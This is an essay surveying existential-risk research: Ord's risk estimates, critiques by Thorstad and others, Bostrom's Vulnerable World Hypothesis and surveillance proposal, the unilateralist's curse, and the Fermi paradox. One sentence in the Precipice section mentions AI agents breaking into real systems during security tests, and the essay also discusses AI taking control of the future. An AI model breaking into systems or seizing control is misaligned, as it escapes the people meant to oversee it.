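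Observation selection effects like the "anthropic shadow" could distort this result, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long humans might need to become capable of science. If becoming capable of science depends on a single chance event, the strictest ceiling rises by a factor of only about 1.2, however rare the event is. In a very dangerous world, the few species that became scientific would have done so unusually quickly, so they would find that their history was short. The inference fails only if science almost certainly couldn't appear in less than about 200,000 years. The researchers considered that implausible, partly because some Africans had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

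Other evidence is consistent with the ceiling. Typical species in the human family lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, and there have been about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Large volcanic eruptions occur once every 17,000 years by one estimate, which is close to the ceiling, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived through the biggest eruption of the past two million years.

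The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons or new technology. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of those odds implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the strictest ceiling. This is only an illustration, but it shows how easily human activity could exceed the natural risk.

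### The estimates in *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, nearly all of it from human-made risks. He put natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he reviewed four of the largest risks but did not give new numbers.

| Risk | Estimate in 2020 | Direction by February 2024 | Main reasons |
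|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | Lower emissions than the worst scenarios; extreme warming now less likely |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | War in Ukraine, a likely arms race, and the loss of a major funder of work on arms control |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | Much faster vaccines, but little new spending on defence, and AI that could help attackers |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | More attention from governments, but a fiercer race between companies |

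These are best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten. For AI, Ord started from his overall impression of expert opinion, that there was roughly an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. He then considered how likely such systems would be to take control of the future. Someone who instead started with a tiny probability, and raised it only in response to hard evidence, could look at the same evidence and end up far below 1 in 10.

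The climate revision has the firmest basis. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most dangerous outcomes less likely. But one reader discussing *The Precipice Revisited* thought "mixed" might describe the climate risk better, because of a long run of unusually hot weather. On AI, Ord had found it somewhat reassuring that language models are not inherently agents. Developers have since built agents from them, including the ones that broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests.

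Nobody can check estimates like these against a record of past existential catastrophes. Ord accepted that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. An error of that size in the AI estimate alone would move the total to about 10% or 35%. Other estimates provide little independent support. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of extinction by 2100, but people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may be unusually worried about them. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilization collapsing, which is not the same as extinction.

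Extinction is also hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where humans live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. Ord himself said scientists knew of no way for a war with the arsenals of the time to do this. His figures also cover the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is even harder to estimate because people disagree about what that potential is.

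That disagreement is central to *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. They argued that the field had been built on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the study of extinction with a moral view that few people hold. A definition of existential catastrophe based on lost potential could include a future in which humanity stays on Earth and lives modestly and well. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the long-term future, learn more from established methods of risk assessment, and give a wider range of people a say in policy. They also worried that people could use the enormous stakes to justify dangerous remedies.

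The criticism applies more to *The Precipice* than to the upper limit on natural extinction risk, which requires no view about what humanity should become. Ord's trajectory framework falls in between, since people with many different values can use it, but only if they accept that value adds up over time. Wider participation would make the choice of values more legitimate but wouldn't necessarily help people in the distant future, who can't take part.

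### Does high risk make safety less valuable?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the more dangerous the world is, the less valuable it is to make it safer, though the opposite seems natural. He uses a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of all later centuries is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that is four centuries' worth, and at 0.1% it is 999.

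Suppose someone can halve this century's risk without affecting later ones. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching the next century. Reaching it is worth five centuries, the next one and four more on average, so the action is worth half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds one percentage point, but reaching the next century is worth fifty, so the action is again worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one extra century.

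If existential risk stays at 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth only five years, not the more than 10 million that Bostrom estimated. The results differ because Bostrom assumed a civilization that survives the present danger will last for a very long time. To last a billion years on average, it would need a risk of only about one in ten million per century.

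The most promising way to reconcile high risk now with a long future is the "time of perils" hypothesis, under which risk is high for a few centuries and then falls sharply. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if risk later falls to 0.1% per century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If it lasts twenty, the cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not survive the period anyway. Assuming that value grows over time helps less than one might expect. If each century's value grows with the square of its number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries even if risk stays at 20% in later centuries.

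Thorstad found the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replied that uniting the world's countries might make each government care about up to twenty times as many people, a factor far smaller than the reduction in risk the argument needs. Ord's goal was "existential security", in which institutions and treaties keep risk permanently low, but describing this goal doesn't show that humanity is likely to reach it.

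Thorstad set aside an argument that was especially important at FHI, which was that a superintelligence or a singleton might be able to manage every later risk and so end the dangerous period quickly. If so, reducing the risk from AI could still have astronomical value, because it would help decide whether humanity reaches that safer state. His paper therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's conclusion, but it shows that the conclusion requires a prediction about the future as well as an ethical theory.

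### Growth and the time of perils

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic reason for risk to fall, and developed it with Philip Trammell, partly with FHI's support. In the simplest model in their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose civilization must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18% if that takes a hundred years and about 10% if it takes fifty. Stopping there is the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk becomes a near-certainty if it continues forever. If no later stage is safe, catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology advances.

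Catastrophe here depends on how long civilization remains exposed to danger. This looks very different from Ord's case in which catastrophe follows from reaching a certain technology, so faster progress brings the end forward.

In a second model, later stages might be safer because society can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous production process. Society consumes a share, x, of what its technology level, A, could support. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than both α and 1. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology doubles the risk if people consume the same share. If they halve the share instead, consumption stays the same and the risk falls to half its original level.

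A richer society is more willing to make that sacrifice, because extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Economists have proposed the same curve for some kinds of pollution.

In an earlier version of the model, consumption was the source of danger. Thorstad objected that the risks that worry most researchers come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model, in which technology directly raises the risk, answers this objection. It doesn't fully answer another of his objections, that real governments may spend too little on safety. Each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and elections reward quick results.

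The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, but never doing the most dangerous ones reduces it. Speeding up dangerous technology without speeding up the defences against it can even turn likely survival into certain catastrophe. AI may well fit one of these cases, especially if companies are racing. In the abstract of a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", which still allows for growth that is too fast.

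### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

After FHI closed, Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view he had outlined in 2003. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so a year's delay is a serious loss for someone who cares only about people alive now, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* it hardly matters.

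In his first model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on curing ageing, and would fall to about 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

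Even when the risk is below the threshold, waiting may be better than launching immediately because it may make the launch safer. In most of Bostrom's models, the best delay is a few years at most. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and it achieves little if progress is very slow. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, while those who are old or ill have reason to want an earlier launch. Effective anti-ageing medicine from another source could justify a much longer delay.

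He expects safety research to improve fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. But a developer with close competitors might be unable to wait that long, a problem he also raises in his essay on openness.

When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom said he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk, but had left that for future work that "might never get done". He also appears to have replied in the discussion of the post that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Another reply, to a reader who rejected that view as a basis for public decisions, pointed out that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight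 to foreigners. This describes politics fairly but doesn't justify leaving out future generations.

The 97% figure is therefore not Bostrom's overall judgement of how much risk is acceptable. He also does not argue in the paper against pausing in general, though he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, push development into military projects or less careful countries, or let computing power build up and lead to a sudden, more dangerous advance later. Enforcing it might also require a powerful system of control, which could move the world towards totalitarianism.

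## Could a new technology make catastrophe the default?

Seven years before his paper on timing, Bostrom (2019) asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* what it would take to survive an invention so dangerous that ordinary laws and policing could not contain it. He concluded that a general defence would require constant surveillance of everyone and a global authority able to overrule any country. The 2019 paper gives the full argument for what the desiderata paper had called conditional stabilization.

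### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people can't un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck.

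Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear history. An atomic bomb requires materials that are very hard to produce, so only nine states have one. But nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagined a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a bomb from common materials. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret, and a ban on nuclear physics would have led people to guess at the reason. After the first cities were destroyed, governments would have turned to informants, police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down altogether.

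The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
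- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. In 2019, 15% was more than a billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share. He chose a threshold below extinction because even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent a disaster of this size.

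### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage | "Safe first strike", a nuclear rivalry in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | "Worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions |
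| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause the disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment destroys the planet |

A Type 1 technology could destroy civilization even if each person could use it to destroy only a city, because hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy one. The other types don't require malicious people. In Type 2a, each side may attack only because it fears that the other will. Bostrom also put the race to build superintelligence in Type 2a.

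For Type 0, he pointed to two calculations by American nuclear scientists. Before the first bomb test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 they predicted that another bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. If they had made their mistake in the earlier calculation, and the atmosphere had been able to burn, all life on Earth might have ended. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) credits FHI and CSER, among others, with making it harder for physicists to dismiss such risks with weak arguments. It also warns of Pascal's mugging, since there are endless improbable disasters to worry about.

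### Why Bostrom turned to policing and global governance

The definition of the hypothesis suggests four ways to make the world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thought the first two could give only limited protection.

Stopping all technological development would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A more selective approach is **differential technological development**, which Bostrom had proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that the defence ideally arrives before the threat.

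A common objection is that if one scientist holds back, another will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom replied that a scientist whose work can't change the date of a discovery is wasting time and money. If the work can change the date, delaying the discovery by a month may be valuable when the world is in danger every month until a defence is ready. But the principle offers no lasting protection where attack remains much easier than defence.

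Changing people's motives would help most with Type 2a, where a few governments decide, and would do little for Type 1. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from a Type 1 technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause devastation. Suppose that number is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and 10,000 on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. The range covers four steps, and halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of a step, so the chance of devastation falls by about 7.5 percentage points.

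He also considered secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution. Each would work against some threats, but other scientists can rediscover a secret, common materials are impossible to control, and some people don't care whether they get caught.

That left policing, which could stop individuals in Type 1, and governance by a global authority, which could stop states from attacking one another in Type 2a or evading limits on emissions in Type 2b. Some threats would need both. If a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if its aim was to protect their privacy.

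Bostrom claimed that the combination would deal with most vulnerabilities, but it gives little protection against Type 0. By his definition, a Type 0 disaster happens even when the key actors coordinate well, because they wrongly believe the technology is worth using, and a world government could make the same mistake.

### The surveillance thought experiment

To show what extremely effective policing might look like, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a computer system, where AI looks for suspicious activity and reports it to a human "freedom officer". The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers.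 Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

Bostrom calculated that monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the total is about $1.06 trillion. That is 0.8% of world output in 2017 after adjusting for price differences between countries, but 1.3% at market exchange rates. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of the cost in 2019. Bostrom thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

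Waiting until a threat appears might leave too little time. Bostrom imagined a laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might have days or hours to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. International agreements are also slow. Decades of nuclear danger during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, although countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admitted that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

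### What Bostrom did and did not recommend

Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false. He presented the argument as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with its weight depending on how likely the hypothesis is. He said he was not judging whether they would be desirable overall. He suggested that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures in biotechnology, such as background checks, better tracking of key equipment, and protection for whistleblowers.

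Readers still disagree about what Bostrom was recommending. Maxwell Tabarrok criticized the proposal in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, and a commenter objected in the discussion that Bostrom had only analysed it. Tabarrok pointed to the list of policy implications at the top of the paper, where Bostrom wrote that a general defence against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom was describing a requirement rather than calling for anyone to build it, but a policymaker who read only the summary could easily miss the difference.

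As in the desiderata paper, Bostrom allowed that a single dominant power could do the stabilizing. Anyone who cares about legitimacy will need other arguments to rule that out.

### The risk of tyranny

The obvious criticism is that the proposed remedy could itself be catastrophic. Bostrom repeated his earlier warnings about automated surveillance and singletons, and added that constant monitoring could pressure people into conformity. He replied that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve its use and saw only the information they needed. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection from mass destruction.

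Catherine Brewer's *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2022) argued that surveillance would do harm even if well-meaning people ran it with democratic consent. People form unusual ideas more easily in private, and a society that trusted a single system might neglect its other defences. Governments would also be tempted to use the system against lesser offences. Bostrom's case supports this last worry, since he argued that the system could pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, but the danger of mass destruction justifies suppressing only acts that nearly everybody opposes.

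In *Existential security*, a commentary in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, Hobson and Corry (2023) saw it as the most dramatic example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They feared that a "global security elite" would act in humanity's name while serving the interests of powerful countries. Limiting what the system's operators can see wouldn't solve that problem, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as a threat.

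Ćirković writes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule also creates people who want to destroy civilization. He named the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Tyranny itself is a greater danger than the people it creates, since by Bostrom's reasoning about the residual, even doubling their number might increase the danger only modestly.

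In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen was wary of Bostrom's scheme but asked whether surveillance could come with guarantees strong enough to protect liberty. He was encouraged that most existing systems have little outside oversight, since that leaves a lot of room for improvement. He was also surprised by how little harm technology companies had done with all they know about people. But companies can't arrest anyone, so their record is weak evidence of how a police force would behave.

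### Do such inventions exist?

Nielsen pointed out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the ordinary way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever invent. He contrasted it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such a technology is extremely unlikely, and complained that many people accept it without arguing for it. In the 1940s, an American admiral with long experience of explosives insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The bomb seemed absurd until physicists understood the processes behind it, and other dangers may be equally hard to imagine now.

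The absence of a catastrophe so far is good evidence against disasters that could arise by chance in nature. Nielsen argued that it is weaker evidence against deliberately designed ones, because people who understand a subject can find things that chance would not produce in billions of years. Brewer made a stronger objection to the idea that catastrophe is easy to cause. Terrible acts already seem feasible, and some people want to commit them, yet no global catastrophe has followed. She inferred that such catastrophes are harder to cause than they seem, that the people who want them are less competent, or that existing defences work better than we think. However, the record is short and provides little evidence about technologies that don't exist yet.

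Recent work on AI makes the question more urgent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but adds that technology can also protect against such risks.

### Other defences

Tabarrok argued that cheap vaccines and protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. A commenter replied that a technology counts as a black ball only if it causes devastation by default, which assumes that such defences have failed. The reply is correct, but only by definition. Better defences mean that fewer technologies will meet that definition, so they reduce the need for surveillance even if they can't replace it in the worst cases.

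Tabarrok also did not trust governments to steer technology. He pointed out that almost every country has farm subsidies, though economists have long known they are wasteful. He preferred to leave such decisions to individuals, and argued that faster progress would bring antidotes in time. His critic answered that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may have to use a weapon only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere, all the time.

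Ćirković wanted researchers to map how possible technologies depend on one another, and which branches are dangerous, before anyone develops them. He compared this to how a good mechanic understands a car without knowing every part. Such a map would make differential technological development much easier, but it could also help attackers find dangerous technologies. Bostrom had warned that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information, and Nielsen thought early warnings about AI had inspired several people to found leading AI companies.

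Differential development also needs funding. Nielsen argued that markets provide too little safety, because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not, and objected that Bostrom relied on the altruism of researchers and funders. He suggested taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax", but it is hard to set a tax on harm that hasn't happened yet.

### The unilateralist's curse

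In the story of the easy nukes, a well-meaning person might publish the secret, believing the public ought to know. FHI had already studied this problem in a 2013 working paper, which became *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more people who can act, the more likely at least one will badly overestimate the benefits.

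Suppose 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. If 19 think this is unwise and one disagrees, that one country will cool the planet anyway. Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some, thinking a few rabbits could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

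In the mathematical model, an action has a true value, V, and each agent's estimate of it is V plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1, the action's harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' error. An agent acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five agents in a group refrain is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With 20 agents, the figure is 97%, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

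The same problem can block good actions when any one member of a group has a veto, as on the United Nations Security Council. For five agents, the model's assumptions give these results:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good action (V = 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One agent decides for everybody | 16% | 84% |
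| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Any one agent can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

### Remedies, and the case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They described three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share information and reasoning, though people may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. The second is for each agent to correct its estimate. The winner of an auction has often overpaid because, as Armstrong (2016) noted in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their estimates. Similarly, an agent can ask what the action is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. In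 one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. This requires no communication, but few people can do such calculations about real decisions.

The third way is for people to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines. Holding a vote also means deciding who should vote. If three people could take an action that affects millions, it seems wrong to let only those three vote.

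Deference can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. In the model, majority voting seems to block few good actions, but only because the model assumes the agents' errors are independent. Officials who share training and loyalties may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case a vote among them would repeat the error.

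Bostrom and colleagues defended the principle by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also argued that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that people still conform about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would make them too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that the principle makes sense only where the curse is stronger than the existing pressure to conform. They thought this was probably true of modern science, because it rewards people for being original and for being first.

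## Why do we see no other civilizations?

If almost every civilization eventually invented a technology that destroyed it, which Bostrom calls drawing a black ball from the urn, the sky would look as empty as it does. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle in 1950 when he asked colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and many planetary systems are much older than ours. In *Where Are They?* (2008), Bostrom estimated that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need 20 million years, still very short compared with the billions of years life has had to evolve.

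A single civilization that spreads could fill the galaxy, so supposing that most prefer to stay at home does little to explain why we see none. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and their apparent absence.

### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and expansion into space. No civilization seems to have completed them all where we could see it, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson called this barrier the Great Filter. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the lower humanity's chances of expanding into space must be.

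Bostrom hoped that space probes would find Mars lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets of the same star, it would probably be common throughout the galaxy. The origin of life could then not be the Filter, which would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be even worse news, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the Filter.

A filter in our future would have to stop nearly every civilization. Asteroids and volcanoes are therefore poor candidates, since some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Bostrom thought the most likely filter was a technology that almost every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. For researchers concerned with existential risk, the lack of any sign of other civilizations was possible evidence that humanity was in great danger, even if nobody could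 identify the cause.

### Best guesses and ranges

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the silence should not have surprised anyone. They started from the Drake equation, the standard way to estimate N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Factor | Meaning | Range in the paper |
|---|---|---|
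| R | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets on which life begins | From almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

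People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying together a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues used a toy example to show the problem with this method. Suppose nine factors determine the chance of a civilization arising around a star, and each is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is only 3.7 × 10^−44.

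"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018) gives a simplified example in which multiplying the best guesses for nine factors predicts 100 civilizations in the galaxy. When each factor is instead drawn at random from its whole range, many times over, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded cases pull it up, and half the draws give an expected number below about nine. Using only the best guesses leaves out the possibility that several factors are low at once.

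For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first used values from the literature. Published estimates of N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% were above 100. When they combined randomly chosen published values for each factor, N was below 1 in 30% of cases, which they treated as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 10%.

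They also made their own estimates, shown in the table. For every factor except f_l, they treated each power of ten within the range as equally likely. Nobody knows how life began, so they modelled f_l separately as f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt), where V is the volume of suitable chemicals on a planet, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time.

The time available for life to begin on a planet might be anything from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume in which it could begin is uncertain by a factor of at least 10^20, since the right reactions may need a thin film in a warm place or an unusual concentration of ingredients. The rate at which life arises in a given volume is even more uncertain. If life had to begin with a particular arrangement of many parts, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts. A moderately large protein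 would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to fold by random search through its possible shapes. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has favoured those that can, but there was no evolution before life began.

Sandberg and colleagues concluded that λVt, the expected number of origins of life per planet, was uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. They modelled it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This implies a 50% chance that the rate is above one per planet, which would make life common. But it also implies about a one-in-six chance that the rate is below one per 10^50 planets, which would almost certainly leave the rest of the observable universe lifeless.

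With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% in the galaxy and 38% in the observable universe.

The width of that bell curve is a judgement, and the result depends mostly on it. The exact centre matters much less, since raising it by a factor of ten billion has only a minor effect. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic published value still leaves a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. To restore the paradox, someone would need a reason to rule out the very low rates.

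### What the silence adds

So far the calculation ignores the fact that nobody has found any aliens. Sandberg and colleagues added it using Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the values of N that make the silence more likely. The size of the shift depends on which observation they used:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
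| No civilization found around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches have covered too little of the galaxy to change the estimate much, but the absence of settlers changes it a great deal because a civilization could have arrived at any time in billions of years. However, the formula behind the last row assumes that detectable civilizations go on to settle the galaxy. If something reliably prevents them, the absence of settlers is weak evidence of how many there are. Astronomers may also be systematically overlooking civilizations, in which case the right figure is somewhere between the first row and the later ones.

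The same calculation shows that a low f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, is probably responsible for the silence. When a product turns out smaller than expected, the factor we knew least about is most likely to be low, and here that factor is f_l. The silence reduces the median estimate of f_l by a factor of between 7 and about 10^37, depending on the evidence. It reduces the median for L, the lifetime of civilizations, by at most a little over a factor of two. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that life is probably rare and that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

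This removes one reason for pessimism without making any particular danger smaller. Ord, for instance, based his estimates in *The Precipice* on individual risks. The conclusion depends on the early steps being much more uncertain than the later ones. Sandberg and colleagues found that it could fail if the uncertainty about the early steps shrank below seven powers of ten, or if f_c were as poorly understood as the origin of life. A second, independent origin of life on Mars would remove most of the uncertainty about f_l, so Bostrom's reason for hoping that Mars is sterile still holds.

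### Hard steps

Another line of research tries to learn from the timing of evolution on Earth. The physicist Brandon Carter began it in 1983 by pointing out a coincidence. By current estimates, intelligence took about four billion years to evolve, and the brightening Sun will end complex life in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars seem to be unrelated, so their timescales could easily have differed by many powers of ten.

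Carter argued that intelligent life normally takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. In his model, it requires several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Most planets would therefore never produce intelligent life. The few that do would usually produce it late, and observers exist only on those few.

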